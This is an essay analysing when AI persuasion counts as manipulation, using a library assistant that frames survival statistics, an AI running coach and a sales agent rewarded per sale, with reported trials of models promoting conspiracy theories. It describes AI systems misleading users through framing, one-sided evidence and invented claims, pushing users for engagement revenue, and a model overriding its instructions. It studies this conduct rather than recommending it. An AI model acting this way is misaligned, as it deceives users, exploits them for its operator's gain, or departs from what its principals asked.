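Framing changes how a fact sounds without changing the fact. In the standard example, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Philosophers discuss this as a kind of *nudge*, which steers people by changing the context in which they choose, without removing options. An *epistemic nudge* steers what people believe.

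The three kinds of aim that the intent criterion might require give different verdicts on the four means:

| Means | Aim to influence | Indifference to good reasons | Aim to mislead or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound evidence | Met | Not met | Not met |
| One-sided evidence | Met | Met | Met if the plan needs her to think she has seen everything |
| Framing | Met | Met | Usually not met |
| Bad argument | Met | Met | Met if the assistant represents the argument as bad |

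The assistant aims to influence the user in every row, so an intent criterion that requires only this aim produces a false alarm even when the assistant lays out both trials.

If the criterion requires indifference to good reasons, the verdict changes at one-sided evidence, since the assistant leaves out the smaller trial to influence the reader and not because the trial is irrelevant. The change could reasonably come later, because the favourable trial is a real reason to believe the claim, just as a barrister who presents only one side still gives the jury reasons. Framing is harder to excuse, since switching from "survived" to "died" gives the reader no reason to believe the claim. Even at the top of the table, an assistant that presents both trials only because this reader responds to them, and would have used a bad argument if it worked better, is just as indifferent to good reasons.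 The same honest reply could therefore pass or fail depending on how the assistant chose it.

A criterion that requires an aim to mislead or harm gives a less orderly result. If it covers only the final belief, no means meets it, because that belief is true. If it also covers false beliefs along the way, one-sided evidence is the first means to meet it, provided the assistant relies on the reader assuming that there was only one trial. Framing, which comes next, needs no false belief about the trials, so it meets the criterion only if the assistant also wants the reader to overestimate how strong they are. A bad argument meets it because the assistant wants her to accept a false claim about surgeons.

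Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2017) helps to explain this pattern by arguing that deception gives a person false content to judge, whereas misleading manipulation interferes with how their judgment works. In one example, a seller makes a house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. The seller has told them nothing false, because a smell has no truth value. Cohen does count a literally true statement as false content if listeners would normally take it to imply something false. By this distinction, one-sided evidence can deceive when it implies that no other evidence exists, while framing manipulates without deceiving. His examples end in false beliefs, but his working definition of manipulation requires only means that "compromise good judgment", so it can also apply to a reader who ends up believing the truth.

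### When a true belief outruns the evidence

Suppose the assistant uses framing and the reader's probability for a true claim rises from 30 to 95 per cent. One way to score her belief is by its squared error, the square of the gap between her probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1. Her error falls from (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49, to (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, so her belief is now far more accurate.

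Yet the evidence supports only 60 per cent. Her confidence used to be 30 points below that figure and is now 35 points above it. The assistant moved her closer to the truth but slightly further from what the evidence supports, so two versions of the effect criterion give opposite results for the same change. If she would also endorse 60 per cent under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, the framing is deceptive by his definition.

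Although this belief turned out to be accurate, the objection to the nudge is stronger when we consider the assistant's policy. Suppose it frames 100 different claims this way, each with evidence that supports 60 per cent confidence. If the evidence is a fair guide, about 60 are true and 40 are false. A reader who is 95 per cent confident in all of them has a squared error of 0.0025 on each true claim and 0.9025 on each false one.

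| Reader's probability | Squared error on the true claim | Distance from the evidence | Average squared error over 100 such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 30 points | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0 points | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 35 points | 0.3625 |

Over many claims, then, the framing makes readers less accurate than they were when they gave every claim a 30 per cent chance of being true. The reader in the library did well only because her claim was one of the 60 true ones. The evidence measure can detect this problem in a single conversation, while the truth measure can detect it only across all 100 claims.

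The calculation changes if the assistant knows more than the two trials reveal and frames only claims it knows to be true. Its readers would then end up very close to the truth every time. But such an assistant could do better by telling the reader what it knows, after which sixty per cent would no longer be the right benchmark for her.

The evidence measure also passes any framing that leaves her final probability between 30 and 90 per cent, because that is at least as close to 60 as her starting point. The same framing would therefore pass if it moved her to 85. If it moved her to exactly 60, she would hold the belief that a careful reading of both trials would have given her, so no measure of where she ends up could count against the assistant.

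### Whether the route to a true belief matters

Several philosophical accounts of manipulation still leave room for an objection. In Noggle's 1996 account, the ideal depends on the kind of mental state. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the matter at hand. The reader's belief is true, but the wording makes her notice the survivors of one operation and the deaths after the other, so on this account the fault can lie in her attention.

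Claudia Mills's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, fits the bad argument best. Her manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Jason Hanna instead asks whether the reasons really are bad. If an assistant has picked up the false generalisation about surgeons and represents it as true, only Hanna's account could make its argument manipulative. Hanna's account is also easier to apply to a language model, since an investigator can assess an argument without finding out what the model believes. Anne Barnhill's definition counts against calling the case as a whole manipulation. It also requires that the target fall short in ways that are typically or likely not in her self-interest, which is doubtful when nothing depends on the belief.

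Massimo Renzo's recent work gives the most direct reason to care about how someone reaches a belief. He argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons. The interference succeeds if she fails to do what she has reason to do, or if she does it "for the wrong reason". Renzo is writing about action, but the idea also applies to belief. The larger trial gave the reader a good reason to raise her estimate, but she raised it because "survived" sounds better than "died".

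Being right for the wrong reason can matter in practice. If the reader later sees an article saying that one patient in ten died after the new operation, the original framing will no longer influence her and she may doubt again. Someone who had weighed the trials would recognise the same figure and keep her view. She would also know how much a third trial should change her mind, which the reader who responded to the wording would not.

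Two objections limit this argument. First, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are many notions of a reason, so accounts like Renzo's need to specify which one manipulation interferes with. If people simply have reason to believe what is true, the assistant served the reader's reasons. If they have reason to believe what their evidence supports, it did so only up to 60 per cent. Second, Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some independent right. It is hard to name a right that a flattering choice of verb infringes when the reader loses nothing. Renzo could answer that the assistant has still used the reader's reasoning as a means to its own end. He gives a similar answer about paternalistic manipulation, where the manipulator wants the target to reach her own goals but still imposes that end on her.

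This answer seems right, but the wrong is small. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it does harm, and most would agree harm makes it worse. A safeguard that treated the library assistant like a fraudster would not account for the difference in harm.

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. He therefore rejects the premise that these nudges bypass people's reasoning. Opponents of nudging rely on that premise when they object to it, and defenders usually accept it and reply that some bypassing is inevitable. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy, because it withholds good reasons from them.

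If the surgeon mentions survival first, the patient may infer that she recommends the operation, and a surgeon's recommendation is evidence. But mentioning survival first is evidence only if she would have spoken differently about a worse operation, so a surgeon who always does it gives the patient no information by doing so. Likewise, the library assistant's use of "survived" is informative if it uses the word only for operations it has good grounds to think safer. If it chose the word to persuade, however, a reader who takes the wording as a recommendation has misread it.

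Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, disagrees with Levy about how nudges work. He argues that, at least in "brute" cases, nudging bypasses reasoning and uses people's heuristics and biases. He thinks it can still give them justified beliefs and knowledge. One objection is that a belief produced by a bias lacks the right kind of basis. Grundmann answers that the nudge can succeed given the right background views about knowledge and justification.

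Reliabilism, a natural candidate for such a view, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain why. On this view the reader might know that the operation was safer, provided that the assistant's framing is part of a reliable process. The process could be reliable if the assistant uses such framing only for claims it has carefully checked, but not if it does so for any claim that is 60 per cent likely to be true, because readers would then be confident and wrong 40 times in 100. Whether the reader has gained knowledge therefore depends on the assistant's policy, which she cannot see from one conversation.

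Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while someone nudges them, because many heuristics are good rules and people can set them aside when they see a better way to reason. He worries instead that the designer of a nudge can rely on people's good reasoning to lead them to the designer's own ends. That worry is mild in the library, where the end is a true belief about surgery, but it remains because the assistant chose that end for the reader.

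### When some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging reply more simply that the surgeon cannot avoid framing the choice, so choosing the frame deliberately is not manipulative. She must give the figure as a survival rate or a fatality rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the fact that people cannot escape all non-rational influence does not make it acceptable to use such influence on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he will inevitably bump into people. A rival for the same job is standing near the door, and Jones deliberately bumps him out just as it closes, to make the rival late. Jones could not have avoided bumping into people, but that does not excuse this bump.

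The story defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't prove that deliberate framing is wrong, because Jones deprives his rival of a fair chance at a job, while the library's reader loses nothing. In a closer parallel, Jones notices that a passenger is about to miss her stop and uses the crush to bump her onto the right platform. She is where she wanted to be and might even thank him, but she could also ask why he didn't just tell her it was her stop.

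The library assistant faces the same question, because it has room to explain both trials and can use the same verb for both operations. It could write that 90 per cent survived the new operation and 87 per cent the old one, or that 10 and 13 per cent died. Either version may sway the reader a little, and no wording is neutral. Giving the survival rate for one operation and the death rate for the other makes a three-point gap sound much larger, and the subject doesn't require it. The argument from inevitability is strongest for the order of two figures and weak for almost everything else a chatbot can choose to write.

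### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand provide the best evidence on deliberate attempts by AI to correct beliefs. In their trials, people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model came to believe it less, while people who talked to the model about an unrelated topic hardly changed their minds. Later work suggests that such models persuade mainly by presenting a lot of relevant evidence clearly. These conversations resemble the library case when the assistant uses sound evidence, except that the researchers instruct the model to argue for one side.

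Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method also spreads false beliefs. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory that he or she was unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for it or against it. An automated fact-checker classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

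| Model | Change when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for it | False claims when arguing against / for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 11.8% / 26.5% |
| Standard, with lying allowed | −12.9 points | +11.9 points | 4.5% / 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | −11.0 points | +4.6 points | 4.0% / 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model spread false beliefs about as well as it corrected them. But large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

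For the corrected participants, moving toward the truth mostly also meant moving toward what the evidence supported. In the first experiment, their average belief fell from about 55 points to about 43. That is still too high for a theory that is almost certainly false, so the model had moved them toward both without overshooting. A drop of 40 points could overshoot if the evidence for a theory were more mixed.

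The results also weaken any practical case for using a bad argument to persuade people of a true conclusion. With its safeguards removed, the model made false claims even when it argued for the side that was usually right. When the researchers told it to be accurate, it made fewer such claims and corrected beliefs about as well as before.

True statements can still mislead. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model instructed to be accurate did not, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did comply, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's persuasive effect. Costello and colleagues suggest that it did so by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. One-sided evidence looks almost innocent when the conclusion is true, but here it let a model promote a falsehood with accurate statements.

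Participants could not easily tell which kind of conversation they were in. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction. This matters for Grundmann's defence of epistemic nudging because if a person responds to a chatbot much the same way whether it is right or wrong, her own responses cannot make the process reliable. The reliability then has to come from the chatbot's policy.

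The researchers measured belief right after the conversation and then corrected the people they had misled, so the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People may also be less likely to spread a false belief than to adopt one. In the fourth experiment, arguing against a theory greatly changed what participants said they would post on social media, while arguing for it had little effect.

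That experiment compared four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved belief substantially in both directions. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, mostly would not promote the theories when instructed to. It argued against them in 62.5 per cent of those conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. Belief fell by 14 points on average in this group, and only 3.6 per cent of the model's claims were false. GPT-5.2 was steering people toward mostly true beliefs against its instructions.

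## A motivational push that the user asked for

Unlike the library's reader, who asked a question and got an attempt to persuade her, some people ask to be persuaded. Suppose a woman who wants to take up running tells an assistant at nine in the evening to push her to go for a run at six the next morning, because she knows she will want to stay in bed. At six it sends her a message. She gets up reluctantly, runs for half an hour and is glad she did. The assistant's training rewarded it each time a user completed a planned workout.

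The intent criterion flags this push if merely aiming to influence someone is enough, since the assistant writes to her to get her out of bed. The incentive criterion also flags it on a broad reading, because the reward depends on changing what she does. The effect criterion doesn't flag it if we measure choice or welfare, because she did what she had decided to do when she had time to think, and the exercise did her good. A human trainer has the same aim and much the same incentive, and few people would call the trainer a manipulator for that alone. The broadest versions of the intent and incentive criteria therefore produce a false alarm here.

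### Four messages at six o'clock

She asked for a push but did not say what it should consist of. The assistant might send any of these:

| Message | What it works on | Does "push me into a run" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "You said you sleep better on days when you run." | A reason she gave herself | Yes |
| "Giving up again? No wonder nothing ever changes for you." | Her opinion of herself | Only if she asked for harsh treatment |
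| "Your friend Maya has already done her run." (Maya is asleep.) | A false belief | No |
| "Stay in bed and you lose your 23-day streak." | A loss that the app created | Yes, if she chose to keep a streak |

If the reminder and the lie both get her running, both earn a reward for completed workouts, so the incentive criterion doesn't distinguish them. All four messages are meant to influence her, so an intent criterion that requires only that aim doesn't distinguish them either. The effect criterion does, but only on some measures. Like Tarsney's exercise coach, the invented claim about Maya passes on welfare but fails on truth.

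The shame message could suit someone who grew up with a shouting coach and misses being pushed that way. Most users don't mention such a preference when they ask for motivation, and some developers rule shame out in advance. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), which compares two coaching styles, includes the criterion "Compelling Reason to Change (No Fear/Shame)".

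The streak warning is true, because the app will reset its counter. But the loss exists only because somebody built the counter. If she set it up to hold herself to her goal, the assistant is using a tool she chose. If the app started counting without asking her, it created a penalty for staying in bed and then reminded her of it.

In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) compared similar messages over 30 days. Participants received a daily message that helped them monitor their own activity, stressed the benefits of exercise, stressed the costs of inactivity, or compared them with other people. Of the 93 who enrolled, 54 took part actively. On average they rated positively framed messages higher and negatively framed ones lower, which suggests that people who ask for motivation aren't usually asking for warnings. Ratings don't measure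 whether a message works, though, since people may dislike one that gets them to exercise. The trial produced little evidence of longer-term changes in motivation, and only some participants completed the surveys at both the start and the end.

### Whether assent turns pressure into persuasion

Carroll and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system is persuading a person, not manipulating her, if she knows it is influencing her and meaningfully assents. If she knows but does not assent, it is coercing her. On this view, a motivational push that the user asked for can count as persuasion. They also mention a user who asks a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics. Some researchers have proposed classing all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. The example counts against that rule, because the recommender would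 be classed as manipulative for doing what she asked.

This scheme faces the same objection as any definition that requires covertness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the target of nagging, peer pressure or a guilt trip can hardly fail to notice it. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, hides neither the method nor the aim. Under Carroll and colleagues' scheme, a parent who sees this and does not assent is a victim of coercion, which seems too strong. Their paper cites Allen Wood's definition of coercion as limiting someone's acceptable choices to a single option, but the parent can still say no.

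Some philosophers therefore place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, as pressure that makes refusing worse for a person without making it unreasonable. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes it clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug would be upsetting. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the physician. An assistant that told the runner how disappointed it would be if she stayed in bed would be using the same method.

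On Noggle's more recent account (2025), some of this pressure would not be manipulative. He argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to choose against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. The runner judges it better to run than to stay in bed, so a push that gets her up helps her avoid akrasia. The shame message could still be manipulation on his account, because he also counts influence that induces a faulty mental state, such as an unfairly low opinion of oneself. Philosophers have not settled whether manipulative pressure always works through akrasia.

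Her request probably can't turn shame into persuasion, because the message works on her in the same way whether or not she asked for it. But the request can change whether she has a complaint. The Encyclopedia describes a view, close to one that Marcia Baron defends, on which manipulation is presumed to be wrong, but the presumption fails altogether in some settings, such as misdirection in games and playing on the emotions in drama. A runner who knowingly signs up for a drill sergeant is in a similar position. The sergeant's methods remain manipulative, but using them on her does her no wrong. This view explains the case better than Carroll and colleagues' scheme, and it leaves room to ask how far her permission extends.

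### What the request has to settle

A user who asks for help reaching a goal may not accept every method of getting there. The user who wants to learn more mathematics presumably welcomes good lectures at the top of her feed, but she may object if the feed hides her friends' posts until she has watched one, or shows her a series of videos about people who lost their jobs because they couldn't do algebra, even though these methods also serve her goal. In the runner's case, the assistant could settle much of this in the evening by asking how hard it may push and what it should never write.

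She also needs some idea of how the push will work, which can be hard to explain. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three exercise coaches on WhatsApp that differed only in how much empathy they expressed. Thirteen people used them over six weeks. They struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet daily steps increased more, on average, with the more empathetic versions. The study is too small to establish that empathy caused the difference, but it illustrates how someone could agree to coaching without knowing what in it was influencing her. Part of the influence would then be covert, even though she knew she was being coached.

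The invented claim about Maya raises a different problem. Suppose the runner had added that the assistant could lie to her if necessary. At six she may remember this and doubt whatever she reads about Maya. If she had approved that particular lie, it could not fool her. If her permission was so general that she suspects nothing, she probably did not agree to this lie in any useful sense. Maya has not agreed to anything, and may be congratulated on a run she didn't go on. The runner could easily arrange an honest alternative by asking Maya to tell the assistant when she really does go out.

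The request itself can also be invalid. Medical ethicists often hold that a patient's consent is valid only if nobody manipulated the patient into giving it, and the same condition makes sense here. If the app had spent the evening telling the runner that people who refuse its toughest setting never succeed, her choice of that setting would give the app little authority to push her.

### When the morning self objects

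At six she replies that she has changed her mind and wants to be left alone. She asked for help because she predicted this. Limiting or burdening one's own later choices in this way is called *precommitment*. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after the best-known example. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them, and orders the crew to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about simpler methods, such as putting the alarm clock on the far side of the room.

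Ulysses told his crew in advance to ignore his objections. They had good reason to obey the earlier order, since his life was at stake, the danger would soon pass, and he was unlikely to learn anything at the mast that justified changing the plan. The runner has given no such order, and less depends on her run. Her case is more like setting an alarm clock, which makes it harder to stay in bed but can still be switched off.

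She may also know something at six in the morning that she didn't know at nine the evening before, such as that she slept only two hours or that her knee is swollen. If we extend Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions to facts about her own body, she doesn't fully meet them at either hour, because in the evening she has time to reflect but lacks this information, and by morning she is comfortable in bed and has little patience.

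A sensible rule is to follow her evening judgement about the reluctance she predicted, and her morning judgement about anything she did not foresee. The assistant can apply this by asking once whether something has changed. It will sometimes misjudge her answer, because a person who wants to sleep can usually find an excuse, such as a sore knee. But wrongly excusing her means one missed run, whereas wrongly pushing her could injure her. The assistant should stop pushing after a second refusal, unless she set some other limit in the evening.

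The Encyclopedia's case of Tonya helps show what difference the request makes. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Like the assistant, he is supporting the person's own decision, though far more is at stake than a run. But Tonya never asked him for help. The Encyclopedia finds it plausible that Irving's act is not wrong on balance but is still wrong in one respect, because helping her without manipulation would have been better. One explanation is that he briefly undermines her autonomy while protecting it overall.

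Irving has to guess what Tonya would want from him, and he chooses the tactic alone. If her decision were enough to justify this, an assistant that had read a user's New Year's resolutions would be justified in manipulating the user into keeping all of them. Renzo objects to manipulation for someone's own good because it does not treat the person as "free to choose whether to pursue your own ends and how". The runner chose to pursue her end, and she also chose how to the extent that she settled the means. His objection therefore has little force against reminding her of her own reasons, but it still applies to the lie about Maya.

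Another approach is to ask people what they think once the influence has worked. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month. Drawing on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's work on changing selves, they add that it could later ask whether users approve of how they have changed. This works well for a single run, since one morning's exercise is unlikely to alter the runner's values. Approval is weaker evidence for the mathematics student, because a year of algebra may have given her the tastes that make her approve of it. If she also approved beforehand, her approval is harder to attribute to the influence. Carroll and colleagues warn, however, that platforms have conflicts of interest with some of these preferences, and that it may be unethical to respect others. An example of the latter would be a user with an eating disorder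 who asks an app to shame her out of eating breakfast.

### What trials of AI coaches have measured

The effect verdict depended on the assumptions that the push works and that the runner is glad of it. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial that bears on both. The 54 participants had low or moderate activity levels and already wore an Apple Watch. Twenty-six used an exercise app with a large language model chatbot as a coach, a cartoon bee called Beebo. The other 28 used a version with weekly plans, reminders and a garden that grew as they exercised, but no language model.

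Both groups became more active. Across the trial, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36 to 72 per cent. Jörke and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot added to this. The increase was about 690 steps a day smaller with Beebo than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They say they would have needed hundreds of participants to detect the small effects typical of such apps. Because everyone had some version of the app, the trial also can't separate the app's effect from that of the season or of taking part in a study.

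The researchers didn't directly measure whether people endorsed the pressure afterwards, but the interviews give some idea. One Beebo user reported feeling encouraged, without pressure or guilt. Others wanted more force. One complained that Beebo "didn't really push me to do anything more", and another felt that it was talking them out of exercising. Beebo was gentle by design, because it followed a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons. The trial is therefore better evidence about the reminder than about shame, and the complaints suggest that a cautious coach can fail people who ask for a push.

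In a larger trial, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set goals with an AI career coach, with a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no support. Most of the goals concerned work rather than exercise. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Progress was clearly higher with the coach than with no support, but not clearly higher than with the questionnaire.

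The coach stood out because its users felt more accountable to it and were more willing to recommend it straight after the session. The researchers also asked whether people were pursuing their goals because they valued or enjoyed them, or because of guilt and outside pressure, and found no difference in the balance between the groups. So feeling accountable to a machine did not noticeably replace people's own reasons, at least over two weeks. But people can recommend a coach without endorsing its pressure, and this coach never had to apply the kind of pressure involved in waking someone at six.

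Such benefits may also fade. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review, finds mixed evidence overall, with somewhat more consistent gains for short-term changes in health behaviour. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) reports that earlier research on health chatbots found small-to-moderate effects that lasted only a limited time.

### If the app earns from daily use

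If the app instead makes its money from advertisements, its owner earns more on days when the runner opens it. The runner still asks for the push and still runs.

The effect verdict on that morning stays the same, because her run and her beliefs haven't changed. The change in how the owner profits doesn't by itself change the intent verdict either. That verdict would change if the owner retrained the assistant on daily use and the assistant began aiming to keep her in the app.

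The incentive verdict does change, and it changes most for the streak warning. Suppose that over 30 mornings the reminder of her own reasons gets her to run on 18, and she opens the app only on those 18. The streak warning also gets her to run on 18, but she opens the app on 27, because opening it is enough to keep the streak. On the other nine mornings she taps the screen and goes back to sleep. An owner who earned money from completed runs would have no reason to prefer either message, but an owner who earns from daily use makes 50% more from the streak warning. The extra income comes from her fear of losing the streak and not from her running, so the case now meets even the narrower form of the incentive criterion.

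In the *Bloom* trial, people with the chatbot, Beebo, spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people without it, and they used every screen more, not just the chat. A company that measured success by time in the app would have judged Beebo very successful, even though its users showed no advantage in step counts. The extra time may still have done some good, as Beebo's users reported a larger increase in their belief that their activity was benefiting their health. Jörke and colleagues warn that the friendliness that keeps people coming back could also make them attached to the chatbot or too reliant on it.

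Her consent is also weaker. She agreed to a push towards running, but nobody told her that the owner would profit when she opened the app on mornings she stayed in bed. She might not mind, and if the owner had disclosed this in the evening, her request could still cover the streak. Without that disclosure, the owner can't cite her request as permission for messages that keep her tapping without getting her to run.

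Over several months, the effect criterion could also come to classify the streak as manipulative. The runner might go out with a swollen knee to protect her streak, or find that she can no longer get up without it. The best result for her may be a habit that needs no assistant, but that would end the owner's income from her. If the streak counted completed runs and planned rest days, and ignored days when she only opened the assistant, it would lose the nine extra days that made it more profitable than the reminder.

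## A sales agent whose persuasion happens to benefit the buyer

Unlike the runner, most shoppers haven't asked for a push, and the agent they talk to works for the shop. Suppose an online shop trains an AI sales agent with a reward for every sale. A woman looking at a $100 dehumidifier isn't sure she needs it, and mentions that her bedroom windows mist up in the morning. The agent replies that misted windows mean a damp flat and that damp ruins plaster, so she buys the machine. Her flat turns out to be damp, and the dehumidifier saves her $140 in repairs, which leaves her $40 better off.

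The case meets the incentive criterion because the agent earns its reward by making the buyer believe she needs the machine, whether or not she does. Under the effect criterion, the agent passes on truth and welfare, since the flat is damp and she has gained $40. It does less well on evidence, because windows also mist up in dry flats on cold mornings, so its reply made her surer than the misted windows justified.

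Whether the agent meets the intent criterion depends on what it must intend. If it chose the reply for the expected reward, then under Ward and colleagues' definition it intends the sale, and the buyer's belief as a means to it. It does not intend her gain, because the reply would have earned the same reward from someone in a dry flat. Her $40 gain is a side effect, as the hotel buyer's €40 loss was. The agent meets the criterion if intending a sale is enough, but that standard also covers every shop assistant who tries to make a sale. If the criterion requires an intent to mislead, the agent meets it only if it represents the claim about windows as unreliable.

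### A hundred buyers of the same machine

The verdict under the effect criterion can change when we consider more than one buyer. Suppose the agent says the same thing to 100 people and all of them buy. Those in damp flats gain $40 each, while those in dry flats get no use from the machine and lose the $100 they paid.

| Buyers who gain / lose | Total gains | Total losses | Average per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
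| 70 / 30 | $2,800 | $3,000 | −$2 |
| 80 / 20 | $3,200 | $2,000 | +$12 |

If 70 of the 100 flats are damp, an auditor who examined the sales one at a time would clear most of them, even though the buyers lose $200 overall. The average effect is positive only if at least 72 buyers gain. With 80 damp flats it is positive, but 20 people still lose $100 each, and the other buyers' gains don't compensate them.

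Those 20 losses count more heavily against the agent if it could have prevented them. One question about mould or humidity would have identified the dry flats. An agent that asked it and sold only to the other 80 people would have left its customers $3,200 better off instead of $1,200, but it would have given up a fifth of its reward.

These totals include sales that the agent may not have caused. Suppose 50 of the 80 people in damp flats would have bought the machine anyway, while none of the 20 in dry flats would have. The agent's persuasion then produced 30 gains of $40 and 20 losses of $100, a net loss of $800. A shop that surveyed all its customers would find an average gain of $12, even though the 50 people whom the agent persuaded lost $16 on average.

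### Replaying the sale with a different buyer

An experimenter can test whether the agent would have said the same thing to a buyer whom the product harms. The experimenter replays the conversation, but the buyer now adds that her humidity meter has shown normal readings all winter. If the agent still tells her that she needs a dehumidifier, its advice did not depend on her need. In a second replay, the buyer mentions the readings only if the agent asks. An agent that never asks will give the same advice whether or not the buyer needs a dehumidifier, and a reward for sales gives it little reason to ask a question whose answer could lose the sale.

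Two philosophers explain why a failure here would matter even to the buyer who gained. Claudia Mills's manipulator uses reasons for their effect and not as justifications, so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it moves the person. Moti Gorin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the other person's rationality. In the dehumidifier case, the buyer may reason well from what the agent tells her, but the agent is still at fault if it would have told her the same thing had her flat been dry.

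Gorin's word "deliberately" is a problem here because an agent that has merely learned which sentence sells has not deliberately failed at anything. Klenk's indifference view requires less, but it still requires somebody who aims at the sale. Gorin's account, like Renzo's, must also specify which reasons count. Requiring the agent to respond to every fact about the flat, including those nobody knows, would be too strict. If the buyer mistakenly reports mould and the agent believes her, it has done nothing wrong. A fairer standard covers only the facts that the agent has or could get by asking.

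The experimenter can also leave the buyer alone and change what the shop earns. Suppose she tells the agent that the shop no longer makes anything on dehumidifiers but makes $30 on each tin of mould-resistant paint, which does not cure damp. The invented results below show how often three agents would recommend the dehumidifier in 100 conversations of each kind:

| Agent | Damp flat, machine pays | Dry flat, machine pays | Damp flat, paint pays | Dry flat, paint pays |
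|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| B | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Agent A responds to the buyer's need and agent B to the shop's earnings. Agent C turns away people in dry flats, but it recommends the machine to people in damp ones only while the machine is profitable. As long as the shop's earnings stay the same, nobody can tell A from C, and both look like good advisers.

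### What separates honest selling

Honest selling benefits the seller too. A greengrocer who recommends her pears wants the money, and her customers know it. If profiting from persuasion were enough to make it manipulative, nearly all trade would be too. This is a good objection to the broad incentive criterion, but it doesn't clear the dehumidifier agent of manipulation. The greengrocer talks about her pears because she wants to sell them, but whether she calls them ripe depends on the pears. The dehumidifier agent's reward explains both why it talks about damp and why it tells the buyer that her flat has it.

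Honest selling doesn't require neutrality. The greengrocer can praise what she has and leave customers to find the supermarket's prices for themselves. But she must not make claims she has no grounds for, or keep recommending the pears to someone who says that pears make him ill. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, sets a similar standard for AI sales agents, which should recommend no purchase if nothing fits. Tannenbaum notes that an adviser's and a seller's goals often align when the product suits the buyer and can diverge when it doesn't.

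Tannenbaum also ran a small pilot in which GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model, advised buyers on invented products. The model proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios when told to act as a responsible sales representative, but in only two when told to act as a general assistant. It clearly recommended the best-fitting product in three of the five scenarios under each instruction. Five scenarios are far too few to support a conclusion, but the result illustrates how an instruction to sell can make a model push harder without improving its recommendations.

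The greengrocer may be honest only because her customers come back every week. If so, she resembles agent C, and she might start lying if she moved her stall to a railway station, where few customers return. Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that wherever people reward effective influence, they create a strong incentive to turn from rational persuasion to more effective but morally dubious methods. Training can move an AI agent towards such methods without anybody deciding to lie.

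### Training models to win customers

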